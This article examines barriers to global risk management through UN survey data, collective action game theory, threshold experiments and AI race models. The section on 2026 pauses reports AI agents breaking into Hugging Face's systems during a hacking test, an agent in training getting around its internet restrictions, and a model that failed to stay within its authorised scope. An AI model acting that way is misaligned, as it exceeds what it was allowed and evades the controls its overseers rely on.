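# Barriers to global risk management: weak governance, distrust and poor information

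## How global risks are managed, and what practitioners say gets in the way

A global risk is an event or condition that would seriously harm a large part of humanity, such as a world war, a new pandemic or unchecked climate change. Global risk management means foreseeing such events, making them less likely and limiting the damage they do. Governments do most of it, with help from international organisations, companies and researchers. Viruses and fallout cross borders, so even a well-prepared country depends on what other countries do. Governments have therefore set up treaties, agencies and summits to manage these risks together. Governments often fail to do so, even when everyone involved knows of the danger. Barriers to global risk management are the lasting features of institutions, politics and information that cause these failures.

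The United Nations has no official definition of a global risk. The definition above follows the working definition in the UN's first *Global Risk Report*, published in July 2025 and based on a 2024 survey. The original wording also includes harm to the planet. The report's 28 risks range from supply chain collapse and economic stagnation to weapons of mass destruction. The narrower term global catastrophic risk covers the extreme end, such as nuclear war, a very deadly pandemic or loss of human control over advanced AI. Nobody has settled where the extreme end begins, and lists differ. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026* has chapters on catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, but none on pandemics.

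### The chain of risk management

Managing a risk takes five steps: detecting the danger, assessing how likely and how harmful it is, deciding what to do, acting on the decision, and checking that others act too. In the COVID-19 outbreak, doctors in Wuhan, China, detected an unusual pneumonia, and epidemiologists assessed how easily the virus spread and how often it killed. Governments decided whether to close borders and schools, and acted by testing, treating and eventually vaccinating their populations. The last step required checking whether each government reported its cases honestly and kept its promises to other governments, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had no power to inspect.

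A failure at one step can waste the work done at the others. Detecting a risk early doesn't protect people if governments can't agree on a response, and an agreement achieves little if no one can tell who breaks it. Checking compliance is also much harder between countries than within one. A national regulator can fine a factory that ignores the rules, but no authority has similar power over governments, so each government has to judge for itself whether the others are complying.

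### The 2024 survey and its list of barriers

The UN has twice collected the views of people who work on global risks about where this chain breaks. For the first report, it ran an online survey between February and May 2024. It approached member governments, civil society organisations with consultative status at the UN, businesses in the UN Global Compact (the UN's network for companies), risk experts and academics, and its own staff. Of 1,786 responses, the analysts kept 1,111, from 136 countries. They discarded 511 because the respondent had completed less than 53 per cent of the main questions, 144 because the respondent had not given consent, and 20 because they were duplicates or the respondent's group was unclear.

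The list of risks came from a separate exercise. Analysts drew more than 100 candidates from over 40 existing risk reports, the Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver assessed them one by one, and UN bodies agreed on the final 28. Every respondent rated the likelihood and severity of all 28. For the questions about barriers, the UN gave each person five risks at random, and for each of the five the person could choose up to two barriers from a list. Added up over all the risks, the answers came out as follows (the shares are calculated from the total of 9,769 mentions):

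| Barrier | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak governance or coordination mechanisms | 1,568 | 16% |
| Lack of political consensus | 1,388 | 14% |
| Lack of trust and accountability | 1,026 | 11% |
| Incorrect prioritisation of risks | 871 | 9% |
| Inadequate data and information | 823 | 8% |
| Strong resistance (public, political or corporate) | 701 | 7% |
| Inadequate funding resources | 640 | 7% |
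| Legal and regulatory constraints | 605 | 6% |
| Misaligned stakeholder incentives | 589 | 6% |
| Technological challenges (access, use) | 485 | 5% |
| Insufficient finance options | 403 | 4% |
| Lack of communication pathways | 354 | 4% |
| Limited access to skilled manpower | 210 | 2% |
| Other | 106 | 1% |

These shares understate how often people named the leading barriers, because each person could give two answers per risk. If all 1,111 respondents had answered for all five of their risks, they would have made 5,555 judgements. If everyone who answered used both choices, the 9,769 mentions came from about 4,885 judgements. Weak governance or coordination therefore figured in between 28 and 32 per cent of judgements, and lack of political consensus in 25 to 28 per cent. Both were clearly ahead of the other answers, but in about seven cases out of ten respondents did not name weak governance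 or coordination.

Most of the leading barriers affect the later steps in managing a risk. Lack of consensus keeps governments from deciding, weak coordination keeps them from acting together, and without trust and accountability nobody can check what they do. Inadequate data makes risks harder to detect and assess, but practitioners mentioned it only about half as often as weak governance. Incorrect prioritisation is a different kind of failure, in which governments know about a danger but rank it below other business.

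The main barriers differ from risk to risk. The United Nations published the top three for each of the ten risks that respondents rated most important. Lack of political consensus was an especially important barrier for geopolitical tensions, rising inequality, large-scale war and mass movements of people. Weak governance or coordination was a top barrier for large-scale pollution, inequality and mass movements of people, while incorrect prioritisation was mainly a barrier for environmental risks. For misinformation and disinformation, unlike the other risks, the main barriers were gaps in data, accountability and channels of communication.

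Respondents agreed more on remedies than on barriers. When the UN asked who could best act on each risk, they named joint action by several governments 2,802 times, compared with 1,577 for the next most common answer. But joint action is also the remedy that a lack of consensus and weak coordination obstruct most directly.

### Seeing risks and reducing them

The same respondents rated multilateral institutions, the bodies through which many states work together, on three abilities. Identification is the ability to spot a risk before it becomes a serious threat, reduction the ability to make it less likely, and mitigation the ability to limit the harm and speed recovery if it happens. The scale ran from 1 (not at all able) to 7 (very able). A selection of the average scores:

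| Risk | Identification | Reduction | Mitigation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Climate change inaction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Large-scale war | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Space-based event (solar storm, asteroid) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

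Practitioners rated international institutions higher for identifying risks than for reducing them in 27 of the 28 cases; the exception was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. This fits the order of the barriers, though part of the gap may only reflect who holds which powers. An international body can collect data and issue warnings on its own authority, but cutting emissions or dismantling warheads requires the consent of states. The United Nations notes that reduction and mitigation usually also need national and regional action.

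AI departs from the pattern. Its scores for reduction and mitigation are almost exactly average, but its score for identification is half a point below average. Respondents seem to believe that institutions are moderately able to act on AI risks, about as able as they are for most other risks, but noticeably worse at identifying them than at identifying other risks. The United Nations lists AI among the risks for which identification most needs to improve, together with cybersecurity, new pandemics, disinformation and space-based events, and attributes this to international frameworks that are still underdeveloped. If the respondents are right, the early stages of risk management deserve more attention for AI than the general ranking of barriers suggests.

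The three abilities scored in the survey cover the first and fourth links and part of the second. The preparedness figures therefore do not measure deciding or checking, the two links where lack of consensus and lack of trust cause problems.

### The second edition, September 2026

The United Nations published a second edition on 15 September 2026, with 1,300 respondents from 155 countries. They responded between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. The three biggest obstacles were the same as two years earlier: weak governance and coordination, lack of political consensus, and eroding trust and accountability. Next came poor prioritisation, resistance from the public, politicians or business, and gaps in data, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint from the UN's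 own news service. In 2024, gaps in data ranked above resistance, but the article gives no counts, so the change in order may not be meaningful.

Confidence in the institutions had fallen. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote in the foreword that the bodies expected to respond "are seen as less able to act". EcoAvant's *Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026) adds that respondents considered every political risk more important than in 2024, and thought multilateral institutions covered all but one of them less well. Institutions still seem best prepared for climate change inaction, though again more for detecting it than for reducing it. EcoAvant also relays the report's observation that people think the response is stronger where mandates are old and mechanisms are already running.

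AI ranks higher for importance than for preparedness. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* reports that AI and frontier technologies rank 12th of the 28 risks for importance, up from 17th. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that they rank 24th for preparedness. The other technological risks also rank low for preparedness, with concentration of power through technology 22nd, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. Diario Co Latino's *Alertan sobre riesgo de una guerra a gran escala* mentions a lack of shared data alongside poor preparation for technological risks, but doesn't make clear whether respondents saw the lack of data as an obstacle for technology in particular or for global risks in general.

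Counting up from the bottom of the 2024 preparedness scores, AI was 21st, so it appears to have lost three places. That change is too small to draw conclusions from. At most about 200 people rated any one risk in 2024. If their ratings varied by around 1.5 points (an assumption, since the UN reports no measure of spread), chance could shift an average by 0.2 in either direction. That could move a risk several places, because the risks ranked 13th to 27th all had overall scores between 3.9 and 4.3. The low standing of technological risks as a group is better supported, because several of them were near the bottom in both years.

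### Limits of the survey evidence

Both reports measure opinion, so a change in their rankings does not necessarily mean that the danger has changed. Biodiversity decline and large-scale pollution left the zone of greatest vulnerability in the 2026 edition. According to EcoAvant, this happened because respondents now considered the two risks less important, as they had with pandemics, and preparation had not improved.

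The choice of respondents also matters. In 2024, 46 per cent of them were in Europe and Northern America. The two Asian regions that include China, India and Indonesia have more than half of the world's people but supplied only 15 per cent of respondents. Only 83 respondents spoke for governments, each for a different one of the 193 member states. Each was asked about five random risks, which gives about 15 government answers per risk, far too few to show what governments in general believe is blocking action on AI or any other risk. Another 579 respondents worked for the UN, for organisations with consultative status there or for businesses in its Global Compact. People who regularly deal with international bodies may notice weak coordination sooner than a hostile electorate or a shortage of engineers.

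Respondents were assigned subjects at random, so enthusiasts for one cause could not dominate the answers on it. But this also meant that respondents might have to judge subjects outside their field, such as a specialist in sovereign debt assessing how well the world can spot a dangerous AI system.

The 2024 evidence on AI is limited. The ten risks with a published breakdown of barriers do not include AI, pandemics or weapons of mass destruction. Large-scale war is the only one of the ten that is close to nuclear war, and the UN's definition of it also includes wars within a single country. The AI category is also broad. The UN describes it as the adverse effects of progress in AI and related technologies, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Respondents worried about biased hiring software were therefore rating the same item as those worried about loss of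 human control.

Other surveys show how much the answers depend on the question. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a comparable poll of over 1,300 experts, who judged risks for the current year, to 2028 and to 2036. They ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years and 5th over ten, according to the executive summary reprinted in MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026). These rankings are hard to compare with the UN's, because its respondents judged likelihood and severity with 2050 as their horizon. C5N's *Expertos en riesgos aseguran tener más temor por la IA* reports a survey by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos, in which only 9 per cent of risk experts, and 3 per cent in Europe, said states are equipped to deal with AI risks. That looks much bleaker than the UN's preparedness score of about 4 out of 7, but the UN asked about multilateral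 institutions rather than states, and its score is an average rating rather than a percentage of respondents.

The barrier categories overlap. The two items about money, "inadequate funding resources" and "insufficient finance options", have 1,043 mentions together, which would put money in third place, just above trust and accountability. Combining resistance with misaligned incentives gives 1,290, which is higher still. (Some respondents may have chosen both items of a pair for the same risk, so these sums count mentions, not people.) The top two barriers stay on top after either combination, and they led again in 2026 with a larger group of respondents. The order below them depends a good deal on how the questionnaire divided the categories. Broad items also attract more mentions. "Weak governance or coordination mechanisms", for example, can describe an agency without money, a treaty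 without members or two ministries that do not talk to each other.

Even a perfect poll would not settle the main question of whether removing a barrier would change what governments do. "Lack of political consensus" nearly restates the failure it is supposed to explain. Finding out whether it was the cause requires studying negotiations to see who objected, what they stood to lose, and whether a different voting rule would have produced an agreement. Testing claims about distrust requires comparing agreements that include inspections with agreements that don't. For claims about missing information, the useful evidence is when officials received warnings before a disaster and what they did next.

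A tally of mentions is least reliable for showing which barriers cause others. Misaligned incentives ranked only ninth in 2024, with 589 mentions. Yet a government that gains by leaving others to pay for protection has a motive to block consensus, keep the coordinating body weak and withhold its data. A respondent who noticed any of these problems would have ticked that problem rather than misaligned incentives.

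## Why states and companies facing a common danger hold back

A government can understand a danger and want it gone, yet still do best by letting others pay to reduce it. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each gains more by leaving the expense to others. Benefiting from protection that others pay for is called free riding.

Suppose ten countries face the same danger, and each can pay $3 billion for a measure that brings every country, including itself, $1 billion in benefits. Each measure produces $10 billion in total benefits, but the country that pays for it gets back only $1 billion, so it loses $2 billion. That loss is the same however many of the others pay, so each country does better by not paying. When none of them pays, none gains anything, although each would have gained $7 billion if all ten had paid ($10 billion in benefits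 minus its own $3 billion).

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoners' dilemma. All ten governments in the example know what the measure does and want it in place, and none is hostile to the others. A better scientific report wouldn't change what any of them does. Companies can be in the same position, for instance when slower and safer work protects a whole industry's reputation but drives customers away from the careful firm.

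### When a minimum number must pay

Suppose instead that the measures have no effect until five countries have paid for them, and that the danger then disappears, which is worth 5 to every country. The table shows one country's net gain in both versions, depending on how many of the other nine pay.

| Others that pay | Original: it pays | Original: it doesn't | Threshold: it pays | Threshold: it doesn't |
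|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

In the original version, not paying is better in every row. With the threshold, a country does better by paying when exactly four others pay, because its payment of 3 then removes the danger. Once five countries are paying, none of them gains by stopping. The game therefore has two kinds of Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing course alone), one in which five countries pay and one in which none does. The governments now have a coordination problem, because they have to agree on which five will pay and trust each other to keep the agreement.

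This arrangement can still fail. The five payers gain 2 each while the other five gain 5 each, so every country would rather be one of the others. A country that pays when only three others do loses its 3, so it should pay only if it thinks the chance that exactly four others will pay is above 60 per cent (3 divided by 5). Distrust alone can therefore stop a country from paying even if it would gladly be one of the five. In the original version, trust makes no difference, because a country would keep its money even if it were sure the other nine would pay.

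### Whose effort counts

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has worked out which dangers resemble which games in game theory. A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country once it exists, and one country's use of it leaves no less for others. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett sorts these goods by whose effort counts toward providing them.

Some goods depend on the total effort of all states. Limiting climate change is the standard example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the incentives are close to those of the original ten countries. Other goods depend on the weakest contributor. Eradicating polio requires success in every country, since the virus can spread again from any country that still has it. For some goods, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid, a single best effort is enough. A country that gains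 more from the system than it costs has reason to build it alone, just as any of the ten would pay 3 for a measure that brought it 4.

In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) adds that countries tend to underprovide even single-effort goods because each capable government would prefer that another pay. He also notes that in the weakest-link case, rich countries have a selfish reason to support weak states, whose failure can undo everyone else's work.

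Advanced AI and engineered pathogens don't fit neatly into this scheme. They resemble the weakest-link case because one careless laboratory may be enough to cause a disaster. But a careless AI developer may get ahead of its rivals, whereas a country that fails to eradicate polio gains nothing. Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, "agreeing what states ought not to do", and the dangers of AI development seem to belong there at least as much as with the weakest-link problems.

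### Treaties that members want to keep

A treaty that obliges everyone to contribute can prevent free riding only if it is self-enforcing, because no authority can make a state join or obey it. This means that each member must be better off inside the treaty than outside. Barrett (1999) warned that an international system without a central authority may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for the group.

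Suppose the ten countries sign a treaty under which all of them pay, and which lapses if any of them leaves. If it did lapse, a country that left would lose its gain of 7. But the threat isn't credible, because the other nine would still gain 6 each by carrying on (9 in benefits minus 3 in costs) and nothing by stopping. They would carry on, and the country that left would gain 9 instead of 7. The same reasoning applies to treaties with nine members down to five. With four members, each gains 1. If one left, the other three would get 3 in benefits for 3 in costs and have no reason to continue, so the fourth stays. The treaty that holds therefore has four members, and the total gain across all ten countries is 28, out of a possible 70.

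Negotiators can make joining an agreement more attractive by having members refuse to trade with outsiders. If an outsider loses more from this than the 2 it saves by not paying, every country wants to join as long as it expects the others to join too. Barrett credits trade restrictions of this kind with making the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer enforceable. Climate agreements mostly lack them. *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* describes a difficulty beyond the temptation to free ride, which is that a country may also refuse to cut its emissions because nobody can assure it that others will cut theirs. Barrett (2016) called the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination", and asked why negotiators don't use it for coordination.

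### Experiments with a threshold

Researchers can use money to test whether a threshold makes people cooperate. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the condition.

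At a 90 per cent risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. One group in ten succeeded at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The results at the two lower risks aren't surprising, because a group had nothing to gain on average from reaching the target. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain, while a player in a group where nobody pays keeps an average of €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €36 at 10 per cent. At 90 per cent that average is only €4, so the groups did stand to gain from reaching the target, but half of them still failed.

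Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know where the threshold lies. Their 400 participants, students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and made a pledge, but neither was binding. In the basic condition, the group needed 150 chips, or 15 per player, and each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer. In the other conditions, a spinning wheel set the threshold (100 to 200 chips), the loss (€10 to €20) or both after the players had bought their chips.

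When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including eight of the ten facing a fixed loss and all ten facing an uncertain one. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When players did not know the threshold, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen had no chance of avoiding it, and four had reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent but lost when the wheel was spun. Average purchases were under 80 chips, compared with over 150 when the threshold was known.

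Cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain because each chip then costs its buyer more than it returns. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, a player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore leaves the players with the same problem as the original ten countries, where a contribution benefits the group but loses money for the contributor.

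When the threshold was unknown, players also proposed higher targets (about 166 chips on average, compared with about 150 when it was known) but bought half as many chips. Between 75 and 82 per cent bought less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent bought at least as much as they had pledged.

From the same arithmetic, the authors could predict how much uncertainty is too much. Buying the last chip pays as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips (the €15 loss divided by the chip's net cost of €0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that line:

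| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. Beyond the line, no group succeeded, even when the range was cut from 100 chips to 20. (The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are apparently the same sessions, not a replication.) If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, research that reduces a wide uncertainty may do nothing for cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

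Nobody knows at what level of AI capability loss of control becomes likely, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all. If the experiment's result applies to AI, this uncertainty is a worse obstacle than disagreement about how much damage would follow. But the experiment provides only limited support for that comparison, because the uncertain loss was always at least €10, so no player could believe, as some governments do about AI, that there might be no catastrophe to avoid.

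### From students to states

The Magdeburg experiments used groups of six or ten students, whose situation differed from that of states in several ways. All players were equal and anonymous, they decided once, and they knew the odds. They also received an extra €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that they wouldn't lose their own money. States differ enormously in size and in what they stand to lose. They negotiate for decades, disagree about the odds, and answer to voters or party leaders at home. Some of these differences make it harder for states to cooperate, but others help, because states can write treaties, watch each other over time and restrict trade.

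Communication also matters. Milinski's players saw each other's contributions but made no pledges beforehand, which may partly explain why half his groups failed at a 90 per cent risk while Barrett and Dannenberg's mostly succeeded. The games also differed in length and stakes, so the comparison can't show whether pledges made the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a later experiment of the same type, found better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders ignored these messages.

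The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what governments will do. Even in the experiment, the theory wrongly predicted that students would buy no chips when the threshold was unknown. They bought nearly 80, most of them cheap ones. The direction of the effect deserves more confidence because it follows from the incentives and climate diplomacy looks similar. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments named a limit of 2 °C, then made voluntary pledges that fell well short of meeting it.

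### A race in which caution is costly

In the examples so far, a party that holds back on reducing the danger saves money, and in a race it also gets ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n competing teams has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s, the winner's own safety effort, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

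Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or es, so the expected gain is es × ε/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

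Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. With n teams, this happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

More rivals raise the risk because each team has less to lose by cutting corners. The advantage of doing so stays at ε/μ however many teams there are, but the drawback only matters to a team that would have won anyway, and with five teams each has only a one-in-five chance of that. Halving the enmity would return two teams to complete safety. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because differences in skill then outweigh anything a team could gain by being reckless.

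### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. In one version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams cut their precautions most, since they have little chance of winning otherwise, and a disaster becomes likely when all the teams happen to be weak.

In another version, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety level Δ below the leader's, which leaves it with a success probability of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can be no more careful than that. Two teams that are nearly level therefore give up almost all precautions.

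The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands might be the likely winner, which gives it good reason to be careful. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity (e) and on how much capability matters (μ). Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they slightly lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak and reckless team.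 At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead model two states for which a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. If one of two equal rivals gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, and to about 65 per cent at 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, that chance approaches certainty.

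This changes the result on information. When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if small leads are decisive. In the case they plot, openness is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. As in the earlier results, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capabilities. But they treat complete ignorance as a limiting case, since real states know at least something about their own abilities.

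They also consider a case where the loser's precautions affect the risk, as would happen if both sides ran risky tests during the race. The risk goes up because each state now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and depends on the other's care for the rest. This leads to the same free riding as among the ten countries.

A handful of historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the same period the public launch of the Sputnik satellite set off a close race in space. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, which began in 1971 and ended with the dismantling of its bombs in 1990 and 1991, provoked no race.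 These are single cases chosen to match the model's predictions, so they don't test it. The missile race also doesn't quite fit the model, because the problem was a false belief, and states in the model may be uncertain but are never misled. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race down.

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, which describes much of current AI development, and low when researchers are still searching for a method that works. Both models also leave out much of what AI companies face, including customers, regulators and courts. In the models, there is one prize and one moment of danger, any precaution slows development, and a disaster hurts all sides equally.

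### Calls for restraint and unilateral pauses in 2026

In December 2025, Dasdan applied this kind of reasoning to the AI industry in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written partly with AI tools, and stated that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize".

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the rule s = Δ/e, under which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

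In July, employees of AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call to slow down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

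One would expect people in a collective action problem to make such appeals. Each company would lose by slowing down alone but could gain if all slowed down, provided it could check that the others had. But appeals are easy to make, and the Magdeburg students proposed their highest targets in the games where they contributed least. A company's support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it would keep to one.

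Companies' voluntary pauses are harder to reconcile with the race model. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

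In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

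One explanation is that the harm no longer fell on everyone equally. A company whose agents break into another firm faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so precautions protect the company that takes them. In the ten-country example, this would mean that the measure yields more than 3 to the country that adopts it. The model's assumption that caution always reduces performance may also be wrong here, since customers want agents that follow their instructions.

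The pauses may also have hurt the companies little, since two weeks is a short time and small leads may not decide the race. A comfortable lead would make pausing less risky too, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work over the summer, and they can't both have been far ahead. Reciprocity is another possible explanation. As Dasdan notes, game theorists have shown that rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they are patient and can observe each other's actions. The pauses came close together, but that doesn't establish that either company was responding to the other, and outsiders can observe very little of what happens in a training run.

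These explanations lead to different expectations. If companies pause because their own systems have embarrassed or endangered them, they will pause after incidents, resume once the immediate problem is under control, and do much less about dangers that would fall mainly on other people. If they pause only because they lose little by it, they will resume when a rival pulls ahead. A pause that continued after a competitor released a stronger model would be much better evidence against the race model than the two-week pause in August. OpenAI's September pause could provide that evidence, because the company tied its end to additional safeguards rather than to a date.

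## Gaps in the mandates, powers and capacity of international bodies

A company or government that holds back from a race needs a way to check that its rivals are holding back too, and for many global risks no international body can do this. Weak governance and coordination, the barrier that topped both UN surveys, includes several kinds of failure. A governance gap is a risk, country, power or task that no international body or rule covers adequately.

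### Five kinds of gap

States have never given any global organisation a mandate to manage certain risks, such as volcanic eruptions. Volcanologists share data through scientific networks, but countries use different alert levels. Observatories might detect a giant eruption in advance, but no organisation would have a duty to get states to decide together how to respond.

A treaty can also lack the members that matter most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering, but the United States, one of the countries best able to attempt it, isn't a member of the convention.

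Other bodies have a mandate and members but no power to inspect or enforce, so a government that breaks an agreement risks little. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for instance, lets countries set their own targets and has only weak means of holding them to their targets.

Even a body with strong legal powers needs staff and money to use them. If inspectors can afford only a few visits a year, a cheating state has a good chance of going undetected. Shortages also make bodies dependent on volunteers and on single donors, who can withdraw their support.

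Several bodies may each handle part of a danger while nobody handles the whole. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, in *A system under stress*, describe "one agency for forests, another for oceans, a third for emissions", although damage in one area spreads to the others. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties but lacks the resources to do this well. In an emergency, poor coordination may stop a warning from reaching the organisation that could act on it.

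### Which catastrophic risks have treaties

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the international arrangements for dangers that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of humanity. Rhodes and Kemp did the work in 2019, so their entry on AI does not cover later developments. The table summarizes their findings.

| Danger | What existed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
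| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections of civil nuclear sites, a network for detecting tests | Little progress on disarmament; little planning for the aftermath of a large war |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Health agencies, two weapons conventions | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
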